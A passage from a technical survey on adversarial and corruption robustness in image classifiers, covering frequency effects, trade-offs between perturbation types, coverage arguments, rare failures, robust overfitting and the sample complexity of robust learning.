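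Yin and colleagues propose that noise training and adversarial training both make a network depend less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This would make the network more robust to corruptions that damage fine detail and less robust to those that damage broad patterns. Ordinary networks depend heavily on fine detail. An ImageNet network trained and tested on images containing only the highest frequencies, which people can barely see, was right more than half the time.

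To test the explanation, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest. The two defended networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest. They then added random noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either defended network.

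In the most convincing test, Yin and colleagues trained a network without noise or attacks and put a filter in front of it to remove fine detail from every picture. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur (the effect of frosted glass) and from 68% to 74% on one kind of noise, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. The filter alone therefore reproduced the main gains and losses of training with noise and training with attacks.

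Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate on foggy images, even though fog is also concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which is random but has the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy on foggy images fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest strength and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the severest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but can't ignore broad patterns because they carry most of the picture's content.

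Removing fine detail, which is carried by high frequencies, doesn't stop adversarial attacks. Attacks on the ordinary network used all frequencies about equally, while those on the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies. This helps explain why JPEG compression, which removes some fine detail, failed as a defence.

### Pixel attacks against rotations and shifts

Robustness to small pixel changes gives little protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it made them much more harmful. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks with pixel-wise adversarial training on their grid of rotations and shifts:

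| Worst case over | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and shifts together | 2.8% | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| Rotations only | 24.7% | 21.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Shifts only | 66.2% | 59.0% | 89.8% | 34.1% |

The damage on MNIST came mostly from shifts, since accuracy under rotations alone hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy under rotations alone and shifts alone, so the three-point gain on the full grid is not much of a benefit.

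Tramèr and Boneh use a simple classification task to show how such a conflict can arise. The label is either 1 or −1. One strong feature is usually close to the label, and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, and each equals 0.02 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but when the label is 1, the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is right about 98% of the time.

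An attacker allowed to change every feature by 0.04 can move the average sum from 200 to −200 while barely affecting the strong feature. A classifier that resists this attack must rely on the strong feature. Now suppose the features are pixels in a grid and the attacker can shift the picture slightly. The shift moves the strong feature to a different position among the weak ones, so the classifier can't tell which pixel it is. The weak features are interchangeable, so a classifier that resists shifts must rely on them instead.

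Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do well against both attacks in this task. Every classifier's average error rate against them is at least one half minus an amount that shrinks as the number of possible positions grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. Real pictures are far more complicated, so the proof shows only that a conflict is possible, and experiments are needed to measure it in real pictures.

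Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), found that, on real pictures, networks resisted pixel attacks less as the range of random rotations in training widened. As the pixel changes in adversarial training grew, rotating a picture changed the networks' answers more often. Networks with rotation built into their architecture showed the same pattern.

They also tried to train one CIFAR-10 network for both. In this table, rotations are random and can be as large as 180 degrees, and the pixel attack has a limit of 8/255:

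| Training | Unaltered | Random rotation | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotation | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, then rotation | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotation, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both at once | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Both at once, gradually harder | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |
| Rotation, then both gradually harder | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

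Training for one kind of robustness and then the other erased the first completely. Training for both at once kept some of each, but clean accuracy fell to 54.6%. Kamath and colleagues did better by starting with easier changes, rotations of up to 120 degrees and pixel changes of up to 2/255, and raising both limits in two steps during training. The best version still lost 26 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. Few applications need to recognise pictures at every angle, and a smaller range of rotations would probably reduce clean accuracy less.

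### Why one boundary can't be best for two norms

Resisting one pixel attack can also make a classifier more vulnerable to another. In the task with one strong and many weak features, an L1 attack whose changes add up to at most 2 can reverse the strong feature but barely change the sum of the weak ones, which averages 200. A classifier that resists this attack must use the weak features, which an L∞ attack can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rate, averaged over these two attacks, is at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

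In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) use two concentric spheres, one for each class, to show a conflict between the L∞ and L2 norms. The ideal boundary for a norm is the set of points equally far from both spheres under that norm. For L2, this is a sphere halfway between them. With the radii of 1 and 1.3 that Gilmer and colleagues used, it is 0.15 from each class.

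For L∞, the points within a distance $\Delta$ of a centre form a cube, and in many dimensions the corners of a cube are much further from its centre than its faces are. Place a cube just outside the inner sphere so that the middle of one face touches the north pole. Then enlarge it, keeping that contact, until its outer corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is now at an L∞ distance of $\Delta$ from both spheres, so it lies on the ideal L∞ boundary. If the spheres have radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the space has $d$ dimensions, Pythagoras' theorem gives

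$$(d-1)\Delta^2+(r_1+2\Delta)^2=r_2^2.$$

When $d$ is large, $\Delta$ is roughly $\sqrt{(r_2^2-r_1^2)/d}$, so it shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. In 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, it is about 0.033. The centre of the cube lies directly above the pole, so its L2 distance from the inner sphere is also 0.033. An L2 change of 0.033 can therefore push a point on the inner sphere across the ideal L∞ boundary. This is less than a quarter of the 0.15 that the ideal L2 boundary allows.

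Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on the spheres to resist L∞ changes. These networks became less robust to L2 changes as the number of dimensions grew. They expect the same conflict wherever classes have curved shapes, as they probably do in most real data.

The theorem also bears on a dispute about Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Other researchers had found that its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and said it overfitted to L∞. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do, and that the best decision boundary under L∞ differs from the best one under L2. The critics' own defence had 80% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 8% under L∞.

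### Training against several kinds of change at once

A defender can include several kinds of change in one perturbation set. Tramèr and Boneh attack each training picture with every kind of change in the set and train on the altered copy with the highest loss. The computation needed for this search grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a network was trained on both L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and L1 changes that add up to at most 2000/255, enough to turn about eight pixel values from black to white. Separate networks, each trained on one kind of change, classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under the L∞ attack and 66.2% under the L1 attack. If the two defences did not conflict, one network could therefore classify 66.2% correctly under both attacks. The network trained on both kinds of change reached 61.1%, while the one trained only on L∞ changes reached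 16.4%.

Training on L∞ changes together with rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts worked about as well. Accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could choose either kind of change for each picture, against 8.7% with L∞ training alone. In these experiments the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points, far less than the theorems would allow, and combined training was clearly better than training on one kind of change.

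However, the attacker could use only one kind of change on each picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested mixtures of weaker changes, such as half the allowed rotation together with half the allowed pixel change. The networks had learned to resist each kind separately, but they were less accurate against both at once. With rotation and pixel changes mixed, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

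Combined training was least successful on MNIST with three norms, L∞, L1 and L2. The network looked robust under gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy fell to about 50% under gradient-free attacks. Like the MNIST networks in earlier sections, it had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which leaves gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient. L1 and L2 attacks can still cross the threshold because they can change a few pixels by a large amount.

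### Does augmentation help only against similar failures?

Mintun and colleagues suggested in 2021 that an augmentation helps mainly against corruptions that resemble it. The JPEG result fits this idea, since a barely visible change to the noise removed most of the benefit of noise training. Another test comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained networks on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 57% to 85% on glass blur, both of which closely resembled corruptions in the training set. It hardly changed on fog (90.0% to 90.6%) and fell slightly on brightness (94.9% to 94.1%), though these had less room for improvement.

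AutoAugment's gains are harder to explain by similarity between the training changes and the test corruptions. It raised accuracy on impulse noise from 54% to 86%, slightly more than noise training did, although Yin and colleagues had removed every change that appears in the benchmark. It beat the ordinary network on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Some of its gain on contrast may come from similarity, because AutoAugment's standard list includes operations that automatically stretch or even out contrast, and these may have remained, but that can't explain the gain on noise. A varied set of changes seems to help against more corruptions than any one of them would.

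Yoo and Yoon explain this differently: an augmentation helps against a wide range of failures if its altered copies of each picture fill the space immediately around it. A small change to the input affects a network's output in the same way as some small change to its weights. If the loss is low for every point near a picture, it should therefore also stay low when the weights change slightly. Researchers call such a solution a flat minimum, and networks at flat minima often perform better on new data.

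Yoo and Yoon tested this with five augmentation methods. AugMix blends several altered versions of a picture, PixMix blends in patterned images such as fractals, and DeepAugment and StyleAugment use neural networks to redraw the picture. They measured how many copies lay within a distance of 0.5 of the original on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10:

| Method | Copies within 0.5 | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error under L∞ attack, CIFAR-10 |
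|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 30.5% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 15.2% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 19.7% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 10.6% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 31.9% | 100% |
| StyleAugment | 0% | 30.5% | 100% |

The two methods with almost no nearby copies gave no benefit, which fits the explanation. But PixMix made the fewest errors, though it had only about a hundredth as many nearby copies as AugMix. The ImageNet results are even harder to reconcile with the explanation. AugMix and DeepAugment had almost the same share of nearby copies on ImageNet, but DeepAugment cut the error on ImageNet-C by 12.7 points, while AugMix cut it by only 0.03.

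Noise training is another counterexample. Yin and colleagues varied the noise strength at random between 0 and 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this puts about 9% of the noisy copies within 0.5 of the original, which fills the neighbourhood about as much as AugMix does. The noise also covers every direction, yet accuracy on fog still fell by 18 points.

The theory has two weak points. It assumes that copies can land anywhere in a small ball around the picture, but an augmentation with only a few settings can't fill such a ball. Its upper bound on the error under new conditions also includes a term for how much those conditions differ from the training distribution. This term is close to 1 for both clean and visibly noisy pictures, so the bound allows any error rate.

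Yoo and Yoon's results also show that semantic augmentation does little against L∞ attacks. All five methods left the error rate above 99%, even those that halved the error on corrupted pictures.

### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

A classifier can also fail by confidently labelling a picture that belongs to none of its classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training, including adversarial training and many kinds of augmentation. They tested 21 methods for detecting such pictures from a network's outputs or internal values.

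Adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary network's 76.2%, and they tended to be worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Among networks with clean accuracy up to 76.2%, detection improved with accuracy (a correlation of 0.38). Above 76.2%, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.08).

Some augmentations that raise clean accuracy made unfamiliar pictures harder to detect. MixUp, which blends two training pictures and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, made the networks' scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. The effect depended strongly on the detection method and was largest for methods that use only a network's final scores or particular activation patterns. Methods based on distances or statistics of the network's internal values were more stable.

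## Why covering rare failure regions takes so many examples

One explanation for the failures that remain after these defences is that nobody has enough data to cover them. Szegedy and colleagues supplied the starting point when they observed that random sampling around a picture rarely finds its adversarial examples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, went further and argued that no practical amount of training data could cover all the weak spots of a model for data as varied as ImageNet. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

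1. Some failure regions have a very low probability under the training distribution.
2. Training corrects a model only near the inputs it has seen.
3. There are many such regions, and correcting one leaves the others as they were.

If all three hold, every region needs a training example of its own. The number of examples then grows at least as fast as $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the rarest region the defender wants to cover. (A 95% chance of hitting that one region takes about $3/p$ random draws.)

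### Failures too rare to meet by chance

An experiment with concentric spheres by Gilmer and colleagues shows that very rare failures exist. Their network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors only 0.18 from a typical point. The search took up to 1,000 small steps towards higher loss and rescaled the point back onto its sphere after each one. The training distribution could therefore have produced every misclassified point the search found.

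The simpler network in the same study shows how a model can be almost always right without having learned the task. After a rotation of the axes, its answer depends only on the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers set by training. The network answers "outer sphere" if the sum is above 1. The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 numbers were outside that range. This hardly matters for a random point, whose length is spread over all 500 axes, because numbers that are too high and too low cancel out. The network fails only on points that lie mostly along a few badly fitted axes, and random draws almost never produce one.

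Ordinary training does little to remove rare failures. Gilmer and colleagues started the same network from parameter values that produced no errors and continued training. Its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the search found errors again.

In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the larger network. As the number of dimensions rose from 100 to 500, the average distance to the errors it found fell from about 0.7 to 0.18.

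However, rare errors don't always have to be close to ordinary inputs. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of all digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network that misread 0.7% of digits had errors only 1.3 away. A better defence could push the errors on digits much further away without first making them rarer.

Plain sampling can't measure failure rates this low. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, the method from the first section that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. They tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had stated 500 properties the network should have, and formal proofs had shown that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes and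 10 billion draws per property, and found no failure for 8 of them.

In tests on digits, Webb and colleagues estimated failure probabilities as low as $e^{-250}$, or about $3\times10^{-109}$. Plain sampling would need around $10^{109}$ draws to find one such failure. Splitting, which keeps the tenth of samples closest to failure in each round, reaches that probability in 109 rounds. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 small moves per sample in each round, that takes about a billion runs of the network. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the same method applied to self-driving policies with many parameters.

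The samples left at the end of the last round are failures, so a defender could train on them. The $1/p$ in the argument therefore applies to blind search, and finding a rare failure can take little computation if the model's scores show which inputs are getting closer to it. Webb and colleagues warn that their method can still miss adversarial examples that an adversary would find, because these may lie in a region whose probability is below the cut-off, or even zero.

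### Balls around the data and the tube they leave open

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how little of the space adversarial training covers if it corrects a model only near its training inputs. They assume that the pictures in a class lie on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface inside a $d$-dimensional space, as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. An adversary may start anywhere on the surface and move up to $\epsilon$ in any direction, so a robust model must be right throughout the tube of points within $\epsilon$ of the surface. They treat adversarial training as guaranteeing correct answers only inside balls around the $N$ training points.

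If the balls also have radius $\epsilon$ and the surface doesn't bend too sharply, the share of the tube's volume that they cover is at most

$$N\cdot\frac{b_d}{b_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{\epsilon^k}{V},$$

where $V$ is the size of the surface and $b_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. For a two-dimensional surface this simplifies to $2\pi\epsilon^2N/(dV)$.

An 8 × 8 grid of training points is enough to put every point of a square with sides of length 1 within $\epsilon=0.1$ of a training point. But in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, balls of radius 0.1 around those 64 points cover at most 0.13% of the tube, the set of all points within 0.1 of the square. 1,000 balls cover at most 2.05%. Even if the balls never overlapped, matching the tube's volume would take about 49,000 of them.

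The balls cover so little because nearly all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, just as nearly all noisy copies of a picture lie in a thin shell. Half of the volume is more than 0.09997 from the square. At that height, a ball of radius 0.1 covers a disc with a radius of only 0.002. At the very edge, it covers only the point directly above its centre, so no finite number of training points on the square can cover the whole tube.

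With more dimensions, even covering the surface itself is impossible in practice. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions. In a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it takes at least $4\times10^{21}$ points to have one within 0.1 of every location. The size of the cube is arbitrary, but networks classify about 95% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after training on only 50,000, which suggests that they don't learn by covering.

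### What a different rule for the gaps can save

The coverage calculation depends on what the model does between training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare ball-based training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. They use two flat, parallel $k$-dimensional sheets, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart.

If an input lies at height $\epsilon$ above its own sheet, ball-based training with balls of radius 1 (half the distance between the sheets) is certain to classify it correctly only when a training point lies within distance 1 of it. By Pythagoras' theorem, that point can be at most $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$ away along the sheet. The nearest-neighbour classifier is correct as long as a training point on the correct sheet is closer to the input than the other sheet, which is $2-\epsilon$ away, so that point can be up to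 $2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$ away along the sheet.

For small $\epsilon$, the nearest-neighbour classifier's training points can be almost twice as far apart in each of the $k$ directions as those for ball-based training, so it needs almost $2^k$ times fewer points. This factor is smaller for larger $\epsilon$, but it is always at least $2^{k/2}$. If $k$ is 20, ball-based training needs between 1,000 and a million times as many points.

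Nearest neighbours are not a ready-made defence for pictures, though, because an attack designed for a nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it. The classifier did better against changes that targeted a different model. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell altered digits by up to 0.5 per pixel to fool Mądry and colleagues' network, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 78% of the altered digits correctly.

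*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), a later paper, applies the same idea to neural networks. The Voronoi cell of a training point contains every input closer to it than to any other training point. The method searches for adversarial examples in this cell rather than in a ball of fixed size. The cells leave no gaps, and they are large where the classes are far apart and small where the classes are close. To save time, the search checks only the ten nearest training points from each of the other classes and stops before crossing into any of their cells.

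On MNIST, the resulting network kept 76.3% accuracy under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, compared with 2.6% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained with a limit of 0.3. Averaged over all the attack sizes tested, accuracy was 81% with Voronoi cells, 76% with ordinary adversarial training at a limit of 0.4, and 67% for Mądry and colleagues' network, so part of the gain comes from training on larger changes. On CIFAR-10, training with Voronoi cells and training with balls both gave an average of 29%.

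The MNIST result is weaker evidence than it looks. The tests used only FGSM and a basic multi-step attack. Both rely on gradients, which are often misleading on digit networks. Changes of 0.4 can also turn one digit into another, so the original label isn't always correct.

### Networks are often right outside the balls

The volume calculation matters only if a network's answers outside the balls are unreliable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments suggest that those answers are often correct. They trained a network on 450 points, arranged in a grid on two parallel square sheets, and tested it at the centres of the grid squares. Each test point was a distance of exactly 1 from the nearest training points, which was also the radius of the balls used in adversarial training. Any move straight off the sheet therefore took a test point outside every ball. Yet with 500 extra dimensions, accuracy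 under attack averaged 87% over the attack sizes tested, and training with Voronoi cells instead of balls raised it to 92%.

More training points helped, mostly when there were few extra dimensions. Even with 6,498 points, adversarial training was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors at any attack size.

A model whose form suits the task can learn it with almost no coverage. Putting a training point within 0.18 of every point on Gilmer and colleagues' inner sphere would take more than $10^{370}$ points. Their simpler network trained on 50 million points and ended up with no errors on either sphere, because it only had to get 500 numbers into the right range and every training point carried information about all of them.

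Zhang and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and measured how far each test photograph was from its five nearest training photographs, using a network's internal values instead of raw pixels. Attacks succeeded more often on photographs that were further away. This fits the idea that training mainly protects pictures close to the training examples, but distant pictures may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

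Overall, the attacks succeeded on 37.9% of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly. They failed on the other 62%, even though almost every test picture differs from all the training pictures by far more than the 8/255 per pixel used in training. If adversarial training protected only the balls of that size around its training pictures, nearly all the attacks should have succeeded.

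### One cause or a thousand

Whether correcting one failure corrects others can change the amount of data needed by a factor of thousands. Imagine 1,000 separate failure regions, each with a probability of one in a million. If each needs its own example, a 95% chance of hitting them all takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1{,}000/0.05)}{10^{-6}}\approx 9.9\text{ million draws.}$$

If all 1,000 regions have the same cause and an example from any one corrects the rest, they act as one region with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 draws are enough. If there are ten causes with 100 regions each, about 53,000 draws are needed. The number of draws therefore depends more on the number of independent causes than on the number of regions.

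Several findings suggest that adversarial examples share causes. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training digits, and many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled the other. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 survey by Serban, Poll and Visser, describes "universal" perturbations, single patterns of pixel changes that can be added to any picture to cause errors. If one pattern works on many pictures, the errors around those pictures probably have something in common.

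Zhang and colleagues' main experiment also fits a shared cause. They slightly lowered the contrast of MNIST digits and, in some tests, lightened the background. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified at least 98% of the altered digits correctly, but it was much easier to attack on them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the altered digits fell into "blind spots" far from the training data, but by their own measure of distance, the digits were hardly any further from it than the originals.

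Earlier sections described how digit networks learn to round each pixel to black or white. If this network's threshold is just above 0.3, attacks should succeed once they can make black pixels lighter than that. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the lightest value a black pixel can reach is its new value after the contrast change plus the largest change the attacker may make:

| Digits | Black pixels after alteration | Largest change allowed | Lightest value reachable | Successful attacks |
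|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 90% contrast | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 80% contrast | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 70% contrast | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 90% contrast, lightened | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 80% contrast, lightened | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 70% contrast, lightened | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The success rate rises with the lightest reachable value in every row. One badly placed threshold could therefore explain failures around thousands of digits, and moving it would probably correct most of them together.

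Salvatore and colleagues propose a shared cause for photographs too. They started from random noise and adjusted each image until a standard CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. A region that large comes close to almost every picture, including pictures of dogs and trucks. Such failures almost never appear among real photographs but fill much of the space of possible images.

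The same was true of CLIP, which matches images with text and was trained on a far larger data set. The images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, as did those it matched to a string of random letters. Training on massive data sets had evidently not shrunk these regions.

Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust. If higher-dimensional regions make networks less robust, correcting individual failures is a slow way to fix the problem. But much of the measured variety may be left over from the noise images where the search starts, because noise varies in every dimension and the search stops as soon as the network is confident.

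Correcting some failures doesn't prevent others, and sometimes makes them more common. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures became rarer under changes of up to 0.2, but after about 20 epochs they became more common under changes of up to 0.3.

### The long tail of rare subgroups

The strongest argument for needing separate examples concerns rare kinds of ordinary input. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of a few common subgroups and many rare ones. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, viewpoint and background. Feldman assumes that a model often can't infer one subgroup's label from the others, so it needs at least one example from each.

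In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common subgroup is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then each the only example from its subgroup. A model that doesn't fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

The model has to memorise lone examples, meaning it gets each one right only because that example was in the training set. Some come from subgroups common enough to turn up again, while others are outliers that never will. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the model has to memorise both.

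With the same frequencies and 50,000 examples, the chance that a new input belongs to a subgroup with no training example is also about 17%. With 500,000 examples, it falls to about 2.4%. The rarest subgroup makes up about 1 in 570,000 inputs, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 1.7 million examples. A 95% chance of seeing all 50,000 subgroups requires about 6.4 million.

Feldman's evidence from real data is indirect. Training methods that protect privacy limit how much a model can memorise about any one example. With one such method, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN. The larger drop on SVHN, the more varied data set, fits the theory, but these methods also add noise to training, which can lower accuracy for other reasons.

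Later work qualifies the theory in several ways:

- *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, considers it unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical data sets.
- *SoK* (2023), another survey, points out that models memorise useless and mislabelled examples along with useful ones. Many memorised examples don't help with any test input, so collecting more rare examples can bring little benefit.
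- *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine what it has memorised from separate rare examples. This could save a lot of data. If inputs have six features with ten rare values each, there are a million combinations, but 60 examples would be enough to show every value once.

### When the data requirement really grows as 1/p

The argument is most convincing for rare natural inputs whose labels don't follow from other examples. If a bird species appears in one photograph per million and looks like no other bird in the collection, about 3 million random photographs are needed for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Adversarial training can't help, because it only alters existing pictures. Someone who knows the species is missing can photograph it directly instead of collecting on the order of $1/p$ random photographs,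 but this doesn't work for gaps nobody knows about.

Failures under small pixel changes are different because a gradient search finds them without relying on chance. Their rarity is therefore a poor guide to how many altered copies the defence needs.

A single task can involve both kinds of failure. To recognise the rare bird in fog, a model needs real photographs of the bird, but a program can add the fog. The number of photographs needed therefore depends on how rare the bird is, not on how rarely people photograph it in fog.

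Estimates based on balls are much too pessimistic for photographs, so we can't work out from coverage alone how many originals a defence against adversarial examples needs. A real shortage of data may still cause part of the gap in robust accuracy between training pictures and new ones, but the argument for that would have to rest on statistical limits on learning, not on the volume left uncovered.

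## How many original examples robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with PGD, the multi-step search for harmful pixel changes. Under attack, it classified nearly all its training pictures correctly but only 47% of the test pictures. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test pictures correctly, so it had learned to recognise new pictures but not to resist attacks on most of them. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test digits.

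The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training pictures and on test pictures. The gap is large on CIFAR-10, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest the reason may be that 50,000 training pictures are too few.

### Robust overfitting

Training for longer makes things worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures peaked at 56.8% and then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on training pictures kept falling. The peak came shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. They call this decline robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely suffers from it, and engineers usually train for as long as they can. The same thing happened on other data sets:

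| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

After its robustness peaked, the CIFAR-10 network trained on 50,000 new altered copies of the same original pictures each epoch and became less robust.

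The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures and kept the version of a smaller network that was most robust on them. Its robust accuracy on the test pictures was 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% of the version that did best on those pictures. Early stopping also explains much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a well-known successor to PGD training, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, but plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% in the same test.

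Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, masking part of each picture, and blending pictures. None of these beat early stopping. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled pictures clearly did. Wider networks were more robust but still overfitted.

Early stopping avoids the decline, but even at its best the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43% of test pictures under attack.

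### Two overlapping classes

These experiments can't show whether a better training method would succeed with the same pictures, so Schmidt and colleagues analysed an artificial task in which they could prove limits that apply to every possible method.

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is 1 or −1. Inputs with label 1 cluster around a centre $\theta$, and those with label −1 cluster around the opposite point, $-\theta$. Each input is

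$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g,$$

where $g$ is a list of independent standard normal values and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The centre has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The learner doesn't know $\theta$ and has to infer it from examples.

Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. The noise can then be much larger than the signal in each coordinate, yet one example is enough for a clean error of 1%. For example, suppose $d=3{,}072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma=4.83$. The learner multiplies its one example by the example's label to get $w$, an estimate of $\theta$. It then classifies a new input by the sign of the input's dot product with $w$.

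Each coordinate of $w$ has the right sign only 58% of the time, but there are 3,072 of them. For a new input with label 1, the sum averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,320, so it is negative about 1% of the time.

Suppose an adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.25, an eighth of the distance between the two centres in that coordinate. The best attack moves each coordinate against the sign of the matching coordinate of $w$, which lowers the sum by 0.25 times the total absolute value of $w$'s coordinates. Because $w$ is mostly noise, its coordinates have an average absolute value of 3.9 instead of 1, and the attack lowers the sum by about 3,020. The sum's average falls to 50, so the robust error is close to 50%.

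Averaging several examples removes noise from $w$ and gives the adversary less to exploit. With five examples, the attack lowers the sum by only about 1,460, the standard deviation falls to about 640, and the robust error is 0.6%. With four, the robust error is 1.8%, which is slightly too high. Robust learning by this method therefore takes five examples where ordinary learning takes one. For inputs the size of an ImageNet picture (150,528 values), robust learning takes 14 examples if the noise is again set so that one example gives a clean error of 1%.

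Schmidt and colleagues prove how this number grows. If $n$ is the number of examples that robust learning needs, then

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change per coordinate. The upper limit comes from the averaging method and holds for $\varepsilon$ between about $d^{-1/4}/4$ and 1/4. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses.

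### Why no algorithm can avoid the extra examples

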